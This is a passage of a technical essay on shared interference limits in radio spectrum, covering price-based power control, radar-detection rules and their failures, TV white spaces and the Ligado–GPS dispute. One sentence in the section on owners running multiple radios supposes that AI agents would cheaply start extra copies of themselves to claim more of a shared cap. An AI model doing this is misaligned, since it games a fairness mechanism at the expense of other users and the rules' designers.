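- Σ(i≠j) bⱼᵢ < 1 for every transmitter j, so that no radio causes too much interference to the others.

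In the worked example the radios don't interfere with each other, so every bⱼᵢ is zero and the powers 6.5 and 0.875 are the only equilibrium. With several caps, the prices can still vary even when the powers are fixed. For example, if two dishes with the same limit stood side by side, only the sum of their prices would affect the radios' powers.

These conditions depend on how much the newcomers disturb one another, not on the gains to the incumbent, and in a crowded band the newcomers may disturb one another a great deal. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so there may be only one equilibrium even when they fail. If there are several, each still respects the cap, but nobody can predict from the gains alone which one the radios will reach. *Real and Complex Monotone Communication Games* (Scutari, Facchinei and colleagues, 2012) later presented algorithms that steer players towards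 the best equilibrium by a chosen criterion, provided that the players exchange a limited amount of information.

Even a unique equilibrium can waste capacity, because each radio ignores the interference it causes to its rivals. Finding the allocation with the highest total data rate is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. *Robust MIMO Cognitive Radio Systems Under Interference Temperature Constraints* (Yang, Scutari and colleagues, 2013) compared equilibria with cooperative designs in simulation and found a gap of at most 10% in total rate. The gap was widest when the interference cap, rather than the power budgets, was the main constraint. The cooperative algorithm finds only locally optimal solutions, so the gap between the equilibria and the true optimum could be larger.

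### Finding the price, and who must know what

Nobody has to calculate 4/3 in advance. In the simplest scheme of Pang and colleagues the incumbent measures the interference it receives, compares it with the cap and adjusts the price:

new price = old price + τ × (measured exposure − cap), or zero if that is negative

τ is a small step size. The radios then settle into an equilibrium at the new price, and the incumbent measures again. In the example, with a step of 0.5 and a starting price of 1, total exposure begins at 1.5. The price goes to 1.25, then 1.30, then 1.32, and exposure falls to 1.1, 1.04 and 1.02. The dish receives too much interference throughout this approach. Starting from a price of 2 avoids the problem: exposure begins at 0.5 and climbs towards 1 from below. A cautious regulator would start high, at some cost to the newcomers while the price comes down.

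The scheme is attractive because each party needs little information. A radio needs to know the gain of its own link, the noise and interference at its own receiver, and its charge per unit of power. It doesn't need to know how many competing radios there are or what they are doing. The incumbent needs to know only its own limit and the total interference from the newcomers. The FCC's critics had pointed out that a reading of total interference doesn't show which radio caused it, but the total is enough to set a common price.

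The charge per unit of power is harder to determine because it equals the price times the radio's gain to the incumbent, so the radio needs to know that gain. If the protected receiver itself broadcasts the price, and the path has the same gain in both directions, the signal reaches the radio already multiplied by the gain. A radio close to the receiver gets a strong signal and so a high charge, without having to estimate the gain separately. A dish that only receives can't broadcast a price, so for stationary receivers of this kind, Pang and colleagues suggest a nearby monitor like the one the FCC suggested in 2003, but which would also broadcast the price.

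If the incumbents take no part, the radios have to run the scheme themselves. Each radio estimates its channel gain to the incumbent, calculates how much interference it contributes there, and exchanges averages with its neighbours until every radio has the total. This depends on accurate reports from competitors, even though each would benefit from under-reporting its contribution.

An operator could also set a fixed schedule of charges. *Interference-Based Pricing for Opportunistic Multi-Carrier Cognitive Radio Systems*, by D'Oro, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, studies two such schedules, a charge proportional to total interference and a fine only on interference above the incumbent's tolerance. The radios in its model learn how to respond from noisy measurements of their own signal quality, and their behavior settles within a few iterations. But the model computes interference from the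 gains to the base station that the newcomers share, so the charge reflects the harm to the incumbent only if the incumbent's receiver is near that base station.

Fixed fines also have to be set at the right level. Suppose that in the worked example each radio pays a fine for every unit by which total exposure exceeds 1. With a fine of 1 per unit, exceeding the cap is still worthwhile, and exposure reaches 1.5. With a fine of 3, exposure stays at the cap, but the first radio's share can be anywhere from 23% to 100%, because a steep fine acts like a hard cap and again allows many equilibria. Only a fine of 4/3 produces the 65–35 split, and the operator would need to know the radios' payoffs and gains to calculate it.

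### One owner with two radios

Now suppose the first owner replaces its radio with two identical ones, each with its own channel, a gain of 0.1 and a payoff of log(1 + p). Adding the three exposures gives 3/λ − 0.6 = 1, so the price rises to 1.875. Each of the first owner's radios transmits at 4.33 and contributes 0.433, so that owner's share of exposure rises from 65% to about 87%. The second owner's power drops from 0.875 to 0.333. If the first owner used four radios instead of two, the second owner's power would fall to zero.

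The dish is no worse off, since total exposure is still 1, but the other newcomer is harmed. This happens because data grows with the logarithm of power. Each additional radio starts on the steep part of the curve, where a little power brings a lot of data, so it can outbid a rival that is further along. Making the charge a real payment would not deter the first owner, because its payoff after paying still rises from 1.15 to 1.72.

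Whether this is abuse depends on what the second radio is for. If it serves new customers, the price directs exposure to where it does the most good, and a single radio with two channels would have behaved the same way. If it carries half of the old traffic under a second name, the objective function counts an extra payoff that reflects no real benefit. The price mechanism treats both cases alike. Telling them apart would require a register of owners and a rule for dividing the cap among them, which is the kind of central allocation the price was meant to avoid. Satellite regulation has a related problem with operators that file one constellation as several systems. AI agents would have a stronger incentive to do this, because starting another copy of a program costs far less than installing a transmitter.

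### Wrong gains

Everything above assumes that the estimated gains are correct. Suppose the true gains to the dish are 0.2 and 0.8, twice the estimates, and a coordinator sets the price from the estimates. The price stays at 4/3 and the powers at 6.5 and 0.875. The total exposure calculated from the estimates is exactly 1, but the true total is 2, even though every radio has complied with its instructions.

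A meter at the dish corrects this particular error. It reads 2, so the price keeps rising until the price itself reaches 2, where the powers are 4 and 0.25 and true exposure is 1. Correct gains would have produced the same powers, because a higher price makes up for gains that are all too low by the same factor.

The meter can't correct an error in only one radio's gain. Suppose the first radio's true gain is 0.2 but it pays as if the gain were 0.1, while the second radio's gain is 0.4 and correctly estimated. The meter again brings the total to 1, but the first radio takes 87% of it, instead of the 60% it would take with the correct gain. A radio therefore benefits from understating its own gain, and the reading at the dish is the same either way.

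| Case | Price | First owner's true exposure | Second owner's true exposure | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct gains, one radio each | 1.33 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1 |
| First owner runs two radios | 1.88 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Both gains twice the estimates, price set from estimates | 1.33 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 2 |
| The same, price set from a meter at the dish | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Only the first gain twice its estimate, meter at the dish | 1.88 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 1 |

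### Designs for uncertain gains

When nobody can measure interference at the incumbent's receiver, the radios can allow for errors in advance. Yang and colleagues do this for radios with several antennas. They model the path from each radio to the incumbent as an estimate plus an unknown error whose size has a known bound. They then calculate φᵢ, the most interference radio i could cause under any error within that bound. The cap applies to the sum of these worst cases, Σᵢ φᵢ ≤ Iᵐᵃˣ, and each radio incurs a penalty based on its own φᵢ.

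In the two-radio example, guarding against gains of up to twice the estimates means charging the radios as if their gains were 0.2 and 0.8. The powers fall to 4 and 0.25. If the true gains are twice the estimates, exposure is exactly 1. If the estimates were right, exposure is only 0.5, and the radios have given up about 31% of their combined payoff for protection the dish didn't need. The guarantee fails if the true gains exceed the bound. At three times the estimates, for example, exposure would be 1.5.

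Adding up worst cases also assumes that every estimate is wrong in the harmful direction at once. This is prudent with two radios, but with hundreds of radios whose errors are independent, it would leave much of the cap unused. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, a robust cap on the total still gave higher data rates than separate robust limits on each radio.

### Peak and average limits

Signal paths also strengthen and weaken over time because of people, vehicles and reflections. A cap on interference may therefore apply at every moment (a peak limit) or only to the mean over time (an average limit). *On Peak versus Average Interference Power Constraints for Protecting Primary Users* (Zhang, 2008) compares the two for one newcomer and one incumbent, with both limits set at the same level, Γ.

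The newcomer does better under the average limit, which lets it transmit at high power when conditions suit it. Zhang proves that the incumbent's average data rate is also at least as high under the average limit as under the peak limit, whether the incumbent transmits at constant power or adapts its power to conditions. This is surprising because anything that satisfies the peak limit also satisfies the average one.

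Fluctuating interference reduces the incumbent's rate less than steady interference with the same mean. With noise set to 1 and a received signal S, the rate is log₂(1 + S/(1 + I)), so each added unit of interference I lowers the rate by less than the one before. If S = 10, steady interference of 1 leaves a rate of log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. Interference that alternates equally between 0 and 2 leaves an average of 2.79 bits, because the rate rises more when interference drops to 0 than it falls when interference reaches 2. Zhang calls this effect "interference diversity".

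The comparison depends on the newcomer using its whole allowance. Under the peak limit, Zhang's newcomer causes interference of exactly Γ at every moment. A real radio with pauses in its traffic would cause less. Zhang also assumes that the newcomer knows its gain to the incumbent perfectly at every moment, and that interference varies independently of the incumbent's signal. An average limit alone wouldn't prevent a radio from concentrating its interference when the incumbent's signal is weakest.

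For an incumbent that needs a fixed rate, the relevant measure is how often its link fails, and there the answer can go either way. If the incumbent transmits at constant power, the result depends on how its own signal fades. The average limit causes no more failures than the peak limit if the cumulative distribution of signal strength is concave, as it is in the standard Rayleigh model of fading. If the distribution is convex, the peak limit is at least as good. (Zhang's theorem has the two words the wrong way round, but its conclusion for Rayleigh fading is correct.)

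The hillside dish with 3 dB of margin does worse under the average limit, because the limit allows short bursts that break its link, even though steady interference with the same average would not break it. But a link that could adapt its rate would do better under the bursts, averaging 3.31 bits compared with 3.17 under the steady interference when its signal is ten times the noise. Which pattern does more harm therefore depends on whether the incumbent loses data rate or loses service.

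In *Joint Sensing and Power Allocation in Nonconvex Cognitive Radio Games*, Scutari and Pang (2012) apply a shared cap to a different kind of average, expected interference. Their radios listen for the incumbent and transmit only if they detect nothing. Expected interference is each radio's interference multiplied by the probability that it misses an active incumbent, added up over all radios. A lone radio that misses the incumbent one time in ten could therefore cause ten times the capped level whenever it misses. Scutari and Pang also excluded data sent during these misses from a radio's payoff, because they did not want to "incentivize" undue use of the licensed band.

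## Radios that listen before transmitting: weather radar and television bands

Since 2006, people in the United States have been able to buy radios that listen for incumbent radars around 5 GHz and transmit only if they detect none. These radars include the ones that warn airports of wind shear, a sudden change of wind that can bring down an aircraft as it lands. Each radio is an optimizer that measures the risk it poses and acts on its own reading, so nobody has to modify the radar or install an instrument beside it.

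Engineers call the technique *dynamic frequency selection* (DFS). Sanders, Drocella and colleagues (2019), NTIA engineers who had worked on DFS since the 1990s, recount its history in *Lessons Learned from the Development and Deployment of 5 GHz Unlicensed*.

### How dynamic frequency selection works

The rule covers 5.25–5.35 GHz and 5.47–5.725 GHz. The devices are unlicensed, and internet providers often put them on rooftops to reach remote customers. In a typical network one access point controls several client units, and only the access point listens for radar. It follows these steps:

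1. Before using a channel, it stays silent and listens for 60 seconds. It looks for radar pulses above −64 dBm, or above −62 dBm if the device transmits less than 200 milliwatts.
2. If it detects none, the network starts up. The access point keeps listening in the gaps between its own transmissions.
3. If it then detects a radar, the whole network must leave the channel within 10 seconds. During that time it may send 200 milliseconds of ordinary traffic and about 60 milliseconds of control signals.
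4. The network stays off the channel for 30 minutes, and the access point must listen for another 60 seconds before returning.

The threshold turns an exposure limit at the radar into a reading at the device. NTIA's engineers had found that radars begin to lose targets when interference is 6 dB below the receiver's noise, which for a typical radar means −118 dBm in a 1 MHz channel. A 4-watt device transmits 36 dBm, so its signal reaches the radar at that level if it loses 154 dB on the way. A signal loses the same amount in both directions. A radar transmitting a megawatt, or 90 dBm, therefore reaches the device at

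90 − 154 = −64 dBm

A stronger reading means the device would cause too much interference. The radar's antenna gain is the same for transmitting and receiving, so it cancels out of the calculation, and the device doesn't need to know where the radar is pointing.

This depends on the radar's transmitter and receiver being in the same place, which is why the FCC's similar listening rule for ground links made no sense. It also assumes a certain radar power. The signal from a radar with a tenth of that power and an equally sensitive receiver would reach the device at only −74 dBm, and the device could transmit anyway.

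The threshold is also a per-agent limit. Two 4-watt devices, each receiving the radar signal at just below the threshold, would together raise the interference-to-noise ratio at the radar from −6 dB to −3 dB. Weaker devices have more slack. At 200 milliwatts the same calculation gives −51 dBm, so a threshold of −62 dBm leaves room for about a dozen of them. Government and industry modeled the combined interference from cities full of devices, and Sanders and colleagues say negotiation also shaped the final figures. But the access point has no information about how many others are transmitting.

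### Devices that passed the test and missed the radar

Detecting radar pulses in the gaps between data packets was difficult. Prototypes from three manufacturers failed to detect the test signals when NTIA tested them in 2004. Government engineers concluded that most of the detection software under development recognized only the signals listed in the draft test procedure, so they randomized the pulse patterns, over the industry's objections. The tests could not simply copy every real radar, because some of the details were secret and the devices also had to detect future radars.

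In early 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported interference to its airport weather radars, with the worst in San Juan, Puerto Rico, followed by the New York area. *Case Study* (Carroll, Sanders and colleagues, 2010) describes two weeks of measurements in San Juan that March. The radar's display had blacked-out strips in ten directions. Unlicensed 5 GHz devices caused nine of them, with interference 6 to 25 dB above the radar's noise, and a cruise ship caused the other.

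The devices were close enough to the radar to detect it. On three rooftops where they operated, its strongest pulses arrived at −15 to 0 dBm, 49 to 64 dB above the detection threshold. Yet one model, aimed at the radar, transmitted on the radar's frequency for three minutes before detecting it, and for five minutes in a second trial. When aimed away from the radar, it ran for 15 minutes without detecting anything. Indoors, an apparently identical unit detected the certification signal immediately.

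Laboratory tests explained much of this. The certification signal meant to represent these radars had pulses about 1.4 milliseconds apart, in bursts of 18, and a device had to detect 60% of the bursts to pass. The real radar used 24 different intervals, from about 0.5 to 3.1 milliseconds. Carroll, Sanders and colleagues (2011), in the second part of *Case Study*, found that the same model detected every certification burst and none of the bursts that imitated the radar. Four other devices, as sold, reliably detected both kinds, so commercial equipment could do the task. Sanders and colleagues conclude that if a weak test is enough for certification, developers tend to build devices that pass only that test.

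A device from another manufacturer detected neither kind of burst, although the FCC had certified the model. An update to its firmware (built-in software) after certification had apparently broken the detector. After another update, the device detected all 24 radar patterns. Firmware updates generally don't require a new certification test, and the engineers who write them rarely have a radar test bench, so they may learn of a broken detector only when a radar operator complains.

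### Users who gained by not listening

A device can't listen while it transmits, so listening costs airtime. One manufacturer let users choose how to divide the time. Carroll and colleagues tested its device at four settings:

| Share of time spent transmitting | Certification bursts detected |
|---|---|
| 45% (the certification setting) | 100% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 75% (suggested in the user manual) | 40% |
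| 95% (the highest available) | 0% |

Anyone who followed the manual had a device that would have failed certification.

The failures described so far were mainly failures of measurement, in which the device could not detect the service it was meant to protect, even if its owner wanted to comply. Incentives can also fail, since the detector may work perfectly and the user may still gain by switching it off. Better detection software doesn't remove that incentive, and fines don't help when an owner mistakenly believes the device is working.

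Many devices had a menu for selecting the country of operation, and most countries had no DFS rule. Word spread among operators that choosing a country such as Brazil would "improve" performance. Doing so removed the 60-second wait and the need to change channel for a radar. Some installers also fitted stronger antennas than the rules allowed, to reach customers further away. One device in San Juan had an option to turn DFS off, but it failed to detect the radar even with DFS on. Operators and their customers noticed no harm from any of this, because the damage appeared only on the radar's display.

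Other users brought in equipment with no radar detection. According to TV Technology's *FCC Fines AT&T $25,000 for Errant Broadband Transmitter*, the FCC traced interference at San Juan's airport radar to an AT&T transmitter at 5,605 MHz, a frequency it wasn't certified to use. AT&T disputed this, but the FCC's field agents had measured the signal directly in front of the device. Sanders and colleagues suspect that opening the band to legal devices encouraged illegal ones, but they can't separate that effect from the spread of radios that users can retune in software.

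### Remedies and enforcement

The FCC stopped certifying new devices for nearly three years while the investigations went on. According to Case, an engineer at the equipment maker Cisco, the FCC's conditions for certification barred manufacturers from offering country settings or other controls that altered DFS. They also required devices to pass with the least favorable settings a user could choose, including how they divided time between transmitting and listening. In 2012 NTIA published additional test signals modelled on the airport radars. In 2014 the FCC required manufacturers to secure device software against modification and tightened the technical tests.

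Unlicensed devices are not allowed to interfere with a radar even when they comply with every technical rule, so the FCC could have penalised every operator involved. According to CommLawBlog's *Use of unlicensed transmitter on non-certified frequency brings fine* (2011), it instead worked with the providers causing the problem and threatened enforcement only against those who broke the technical rules. Sanders and colleagues list 53 enforcement actions between January 2007 and September 2019, nearly all over interference to airport weather radars. A few operators continued after being fined. In November 2019, more than ten years after the field study, the FCC fined WinPR $25,000 for running two devices with DFS disabled near the same San Juan radar (*Forfeiture Order*, 2019).

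Tracing the interfering devices is slow. In 2009 the engineers finished their work at the radar by the second day and spent the rest of the two weeks looking for transmitters. The radar's antenna also picks up some energy from the sides and back, so a single device can produce strips in several directions and sometimes none in the direction where it is located. FCC agents later made faster progress by reading the network names that most devices broadcast, but the rules don't require devices to identify themselves.

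The remedies also left out the radars that track rockets at Cape Canaveral. These normally send 160 pulses a second, slow enough for each echo to return from 500 nautical miles away before the next pulse leaves. The certification tests went down to only about 300 pulses a second. Radar staff tried pointing their beams at interfering devices to force them off the channel, but none of them changed channel. Sanders and colleagues think that somebody checking a database of radars may have seen rates of up to 1,280 pulses a second listed and assumed the tests covered these radars. Range staff estimated that only a tenth of their interference was in this band and the rest was in a neighbouring band, where the rules had never required devices to listen.

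When one operator at the Cape agreed to give up a radar channel, another often found it empty and moved in. A channel that others have left to protect an incumbent attracts radios looking for a quiet one, so removing offenders one at a time may not reduce their number for long.

DFS remains in force, and the eCFR text of June 2026 still defines the mechanism and its required detection level. In 2019 Sanders and colleagues were still asking for tests at 160 pulses a second. They judge that DFS prevents most harmful interference at most times and places. This is plausible, but nobody has published how many devices fail to detect a radar in ordinary use, and the 53 enforcement actions are little help in estimating that number. DARPA, the US defence research agency, later emulated the radar problem in a contest between learning radios.

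### Television bands and the hidden node

In November 2008 the FCC voted to let unlicensed devices use vacant television channels, known as white spaces. According to Sports Video Group's *FCC Adopts Rules for Unlicensed TV White Space Devices* (2008), the devices had to determine their own location, consult an online database of stations and sense signals. CommLawBlog's *FCC opens TV band to unlicensed devices* (2008) reported that the FCC also set up a procedure for later approving devices that relied on sensing alone.

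The rules set the sensing threshold for television signals at −114 dBm, which is 50 dB (a factor of 100,000) below the radar threshold. This is also below the natural noise in a television channel, which is about −106 dBm, so a device has to search for known features of the broadcast signal.

The threshold was so low because a television set only receives, so a device can't detect it. The device has to listen for the station and infer whether anyone nearby could be watching. Suppose a television mast stands 50 km west of a town. A rooftop aerial in the town, with a clear view of the mast, receives the station at −80 dBm, enough for a good picture. Somebody switches on a 100-milliwatt (20 dBm) device on the ground floor of an apartment building 50 metres south of the aerial.

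- The building and the low position weaken the station's signal by 35 dB, so the device measures −115 dBm. This is just below the threshold, and the device treats the channel as vacant.
- The device's own signal loses about 62 dB over 50 metres of open air and perhaps 15 dB more in the wall. It reaches the aerial at 20 − 77 = −57 dBm.

The interference is 23 dB stronger than the station's signal, a factor of 200. Pointing the aerial at the mast might recover 10 dB, which isn't enough to restore the picture. This is the *hidden-node problem*, also called the hidden transmitter problem, which undermined the 2003 listening rule for ground links.

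Lowering the threshold to −120 dBm would keep this device off the channel, but not one in the basement, where the signal might be another 10 dB weaker. It would also keep devices on high ground off channels whose stations are too far away for anyone nearby to watch.

DFS networks could also have a hidden-node problem, since their client units don't listen for radar. A client on a hilltop might interfere with a radar that its access point in the valley can't detect, though Sanders and colleagues knew of no actual case.

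### A database in place of sensing

In its *Second Memorandum Opinion and Order*, adopted on 23 September 2010, the FCC dropped the sensing requirement for devices that determine their location and consult a database. In its announcement, the FCC stressed the jobs and new industries that the spectrum could support.

The change makes good technical sense. A database can use a station's mast position, power and antenna height to calculate where people can receive it, and the result is the same whether a device is on a roof or in a basement. Television suits this approach because stations are licensed and stay in one place, so their details are already on file. Manufacturers also no longer have to equip every device to detect signals weaker than the noise.

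Broadcasters objected to relying on the database alone. CommLawCenter called sensing the "safety valve" of the original plan and argued that reliable communications need redundancy, especially when private companies would build and run the databases. TV Technology's *SPECIAL REPORT* noted that no such devices were on the market and that testers had examined only prototypes.

Sensing has some value as a backup to the database, because a sensor with good reception could detect a station missing from it. Wireless microphones are a stronger example, because they move between venues and a database protects them only if somebody has entered the right place and time. But sensing is a poor backup in the hidden-node case, where the sensor misses the signal and reports an occupied channel as vacant.

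The FCC's rules in 2021 still provided for devices that rely on sensing. The FCC text lets such a device start transmitting after 30 seconds without a signal above the threshold.

With a database, a dishonest user has no listening time to save, but can get an occupied channel by giving a false location, much as some 5 GHz operators gained by choosing the wrong country. A database that only lists vacant channels for each device also doesn't limit the devices' combined interference. Coordinators in the 3.5 GHz band later calculated that combined interference.

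## Ligado and GPS: two measures of the same harm

When Ligado asked to build a mobile network beside the GPS frequencies, the two sides measured harm differently, and each had test results in its favor. In the radar and television bands, nobody disputed that a blacked-out strip on a radar display or a ruined television picture was harm, and the arguments were about how to detect and prevent it.

### A ground network beside GPS

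The company, LightSquared, held a licence for satellite telephone service in the L-band, on both sides of the GPS frequencies. In January 2011 the FCC approved its request to add a ground network, on condition that it deal with interference to GPS, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Spectrum Interference Issues*. NTIA's *Petition for Reconsideration or Clarification* (2020) recounts that a year later NTIA concluded there was no practical way to deal with the interference, and the FCC proposed to reject the plan.

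LightSquared, renamed Ligado, proposed a much lower-power network. According to Ligado (2021), its base stations would transmit 10 watts at 1526–1536 MHz, leaving a 23 MHz gap below the GPS band, and its users' devices would transmit 0.2 watts at frequencies above the band. The FCC approved the plan unanimously in April 2020.

GPS signals are extremely faint when they reach the ground, at about −128 dBm according to the National Academies' *Analysis of Potential Interference Issues Related to FCC Order 20-48* (2023), an expert review first released in September 2022. Ligado's signal would be 111 dB stronger ten metres from one of its base stations. At that distance, the part of Ligado's signal inside the GPS band would be at least 12 dB below the noise. The danger is that a receiver's filter lets in some of the strong signal from the neighbouring band. Some older high-precision receivers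 have filters that admit Ligado's frequencies because those frequencies used to carry correction signals the receivers needed.

### Two tests and three sets of results

GPS engineers judge reception by C/N0, the strength of a satellite's signal relative to the noise in each hertz of bandwidth. The first test allows interference to lower C/N0 by at most 1 dB, which happens when the interference raises the noise by about a quarter. This is an unusual exposure measure because the receiver itself calculates C/N0, after filtering. The outside power needed to cause a 1 dB drop varies by 60 to 65 dB between classes of receiver, a factor of at least a million.

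The second test measures an outcome, the error in the position or time that the receiver reports.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Global Positioning System (GPS) Adjacent Band Compatibility Assessment* (2017) used the 1 dB test. In April 2016 its engineers put 80 civil receivers, from phones to surveying equipment, in a chamber with radio-absorbing walls at White Sands, New Mexico. They transmitted satellite signals and interference from overhead and recorded the interference level at which each receiver's C/N0 fell by 1 dB. From this the department calculated how much power a transmitter could safely use 10 or 100 metres from a receiver. For most kinds of receiver other than phones, the limit was milliwatts or microwatts.

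The department also calculated that an ordinary 794-watt base station could cause a 1 dB drop in high-precision receivers more than 14 km away. The receivers would lose satellites near the horizon at up to 3 km and all satellites at about 1 km. Such a station is about 80 times as powerful as Ligado's, which transmits at 10 watts. In open air, received power falls with the square of distance, so Ligado's station would cause the same effects at very roughly 1.6 km, 330 metres and 110 metres.

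The FAA found by calculation that 10 watts was acceptable for certified aircraft receivers if aircraft did not depend on GPS within 250 feet (76 metres) of a base station. The Department of Transportation warned that this power might still disrupt most other kinds of receiver.

Ligado paid for two sets of tests that measured position error. Roberson and Associates, a consulting firm, tested 27 receivers in 2016 and found no correlation between a 1 dB drop in C/N0 and position error. Only one general navigation receiver showed any effect. But seven of 11 high-precision receivers lost accuracy at received powers between −25 and −55 dBm. In open air, those powers would occur roughly 25 to 800 metres from a 10-watt base station. A more selective antenna fixed three of the seven, and the other four had antennas that could not be changed.

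The second set came from the National Advanced Spectrum and Communications Test Network, a partnership of federal agencies. It tested 14 receivers with simulated satellite signals and also measured timing errors and how long a receiver took to find its position. It too found that Ligado's network could affect some high-precision receivers. So the outcome tests found harm, but in a smaller group of devices than the 1 dB test would protect.

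### How one receiver can fail one test and pass the other

The two tests give different results whenever a receiver has margin. Suppose a receiver gets one satellite overhead at a C/N0 of 45 dB-Hz and another near the horizon at 34. It can keep following a satellite down to 25 dB-Hz but needs 33 to find one. Interference then lowers both signals by 3 dB, which fails the 1 dB test. A driver whose receiver is already following both satellites notices nothing, because both signals are still well above 25. A driver who switches on the same receiver now can't find the lower satellite, whose signal is at 31. A position test may therefore detect a problem only if the tester starts the receiver after the interference begins.

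Averaging can also hide harm. Roberson and Associates averaged position over three minutes. If a surveyor's receiver takes a reading every second and one reading is a metre off, the average moves by about half a centimetre. In the federal network's data, one high-precision receiver's average error stayed almost flat while the spread of its errors more than quadrupled. This happened at a signal power the receiver could encounter more than 100 metres from a base station.

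An aircraft landing system can fail if it briefly loses the GPS signal, even when its average position is accurate. Losing a few satellites low in the sky may leave a receiver's calculated position unchanged but make it harder for the receiver to recognise faked signals.

### The FCC's reasons and the objections

The FCC (2020) defended its choice in letters to members of Congress. It said it had applied the long-standing definition of harmful interference, which concerns the effect on a service, and had asked in 2016 for evidence of how GPS receivers performed. It said the Department of Transportation's tests did not address performance and were "not directly correlated with" harmful interference. According to the National Academies, the FCC also appears to have discounted those tests because applying the 1 dB limit to signals outside the GPS band broke with the agency's precedent, and because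 the noise floor can vary by 2 dB even without Ligado.

Ligado (2020) likewise argued that the FCC had always judged out-of-band interference by degraded service, never by noise. The definition of harmful interference supports this argument less than it seems to, because it protects radionavigation from interference that "endangers" its functioning. A receiver's functioning may be endangered when it has lost most of its margin, even if its position is still correct. But a drop of 1 dB doesn't by itself show danger.

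The FCC adopted an emission limit. Each base station could transmit at most 10 watts and had to stand at least 433 metres from the next, so that a GPS receiver would usually be affected by only one. The FCC (2020) told senators that Ligado also had to repair or replace affected government devices and be able to stop transmitting within 15 minutes of a request from the agency. The outcome tests served to justify the 10-watt figure. While the network ran, nobody would have had to measure outcomes unless a GPS user complained.

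NTIA, acting for the Defense and Transportation Departments, asked the FCC to rescind the approval. In its petition, it called the FCC's measure of harm "new and unproven" and asked for more testing before anyone built the network. The Defense Department had about a million GPS receivers, and the Transportation Department expected disruption to receivers used by emergency services.

AEM's *Petition for Reconsideration*, from farming and equipment groups, objected that users outside government would have to prove that Ligado had caused their problem and would get no compensation for repairs. NATA (2020), representing air transport businesses, argued that the complaints procedure left too much to Ligado's discretion. These objections are serious because the rule relies on complaints, and a farmer whose tractor drifts off its line may not know that a transmitter is responsible. The National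 Academies expected even the Defense Department to have difficulty proving the cause.

Some members of Congress questioned the independence of the tests. Dennis Roberson, whose firm tested the 27 receivers, sat on the FCC's technical advisory council and had been its chairman when LightSquared hired him in 2015. The FCC replied that Roberson had disclosed the work, that its ethics staff had approved it, and that the agency had relied more on the federal network's results. Receiver makers, who stood to gain from a strict limit, had supplied devices for the government's tests.

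In January 2021 the FCC refused to suspend the approval (TLP, *FCC Denies NTIA Petition for Stay of LightSquared Order*, 2021). Two of the five commissioners voted to suspend it. A third, Nathan Simington, voted against suspension but thought it "premature" to be certain about the outcome because the criteria for device performance were still unsettled (AOPA, *FCC nudges Ligado plan forward*).

### The National Academies' review

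The National Academies' committee had to decide which of the two approaches better reduced the risk of harmful interference. It concluded that neither did, as the two sides had applied them. C/N0 was the more informative measure because it shows how much margin a receiver has left, which helps predict whether the receiver can find satellites, keep time or survey to the centimetre. Position error was little help in predicting effects on receivers or uses that had not been tested. But the committee rejected a single 1 dB threshold as "prophylactic, but conservative", since most uses have far more margin than that. It would probably have preferred C/N0 if the thresholds had suited each use and there had been some standards for receivers.

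The committee expected Ligado's network to cause no significant harm to most general navigation, timing, phone and certified aviation receivers. High-precision receivers were the most vulnerable, especially those sold before about 2012. Helicopters and drones working close to a base station might also lose GPS. The Defense Department said its tests had shown unacceptable interference to military missions, but it published no data. The committee discussed those tests in a classified annex.

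The committee also found that Ligado's user devices would interfere with terminals of the satellite telephone company Iridium, which neither GPS test covered. The interference would reach up to 732 metres in open air, or about 51 metres with buildings in the way. The US government is Iridium's largest customer.

In a briefing on the study, the National Academies (2022) warned that each side was likely to quote the parts that suited it. Ligado could cite the finding that most receivers were safe, and its opponents could cite the preference for C/N0.

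### Early warning against proof of harm

Inside GNSS's *Opposition to Ligado Plan Remains Strong During Wait for Final Order* quotes Trimble, a maker of high-precision receivers, which defended the 1 dB limit by arguing that measures of performance reveal harm too late. A limit on lost margin protects untested uses, including secret military ones and ones not yet invented.

A limit on noise also handles a series of newcomers better than an outcome test does. Suppose a receiver has 6 dB of margin and each new network adds interference equal to 26% of the original noise, which is a 1 dB rise for the first network alone. Eleven such networks raise the noise by 5.9 dB, and the receiver still calculates its position correctly. The twelfth brings the total rise to 6.1 dB and breaks the link. An outcome test applied to each newcomer as it arrives would pass the first eleven and attribute all the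 harm to the twelfth. A 1 dB limit on the total rise would allow only one network, which protects the receiver but leaves most of the margin unused.

That waste is the main argument against the limit. If the most sensitive receiver determines what everyone else may transmit, a cheap filter in one product can keep a large network off the air. The committee called this a moral hazard, because makers could gain a claim over neighbouring frequencies by building receivers that filter them out poorly. It found that, for any GPS application, makers could build a receiver that tolerates Ligado's signals, and that several already had. But owners of older equipment had bought it for use next to quieter frequencies, and replacing a high-precision receiver is expensive.

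An outcome measure avoids banning harmless transmissions, provided the tests cover the uses that matter. In this case the tests left large gaps. Roberson and Associates did not test real-time kinematic positioning, the technique that gives surveyors centimetre accuracy, although high-precision receivers were the ones most at risk. Filling such gaps would take exhaustive testing of a kind that defenders of GPS consider hopeless. The evidence therefore supports measuring lost margin, but setting different limits for different uses and requiring new receivers to meet a filtering standard. The FCC still prefers performance measures, and adopted them for satellites in 2026.

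### The network in 2026

Ligado had still not built the ground network in August 2026 (Neenan, 2026, *Aviation Groups, Iridium Still Don’t Like Ligado-AST Space Mobile Deal*), so all predictions about it, from either side, still rest on laboratory tests and calculations. Ligado was pursuing a $39 billion lawsuit against the Defense Department and had agreed to let AST SpaceMobile, which connects ordinary phones to satellites, use its frequencies. Aviation groups and Iridium also opposed that deal. The aviation groups and others argued that the deal would make a ground network on the same frequencies effectively impossible. The FCC was still considering Ligado's application for 96 satellites that month (Prior, 2026).

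In a notice in the Federal Register (2024), NTIA asked for information about interference with GPS from new devices that transmit to satellites in the L-band. One of its greatest concerns was a passenger using such a device on an aircraft, close to the aircraft's GPS receivers.

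## The 3.5 GHz band: a coordinator that divides a total limit among users

The FCC's terms for Ligado capped each base station separately. Between 3550 and 3700 MHz, US rules instead limit the combined interference that newcomers cause where incumbents receive, and automated coordinators calculate how much power each newcomer may use. According to *CBRS Update* (2025) by the OnGo Alliance, the band's industry group, 421,000 radios were active under this system in September 2025.

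### Three tiers and a gatekeeper

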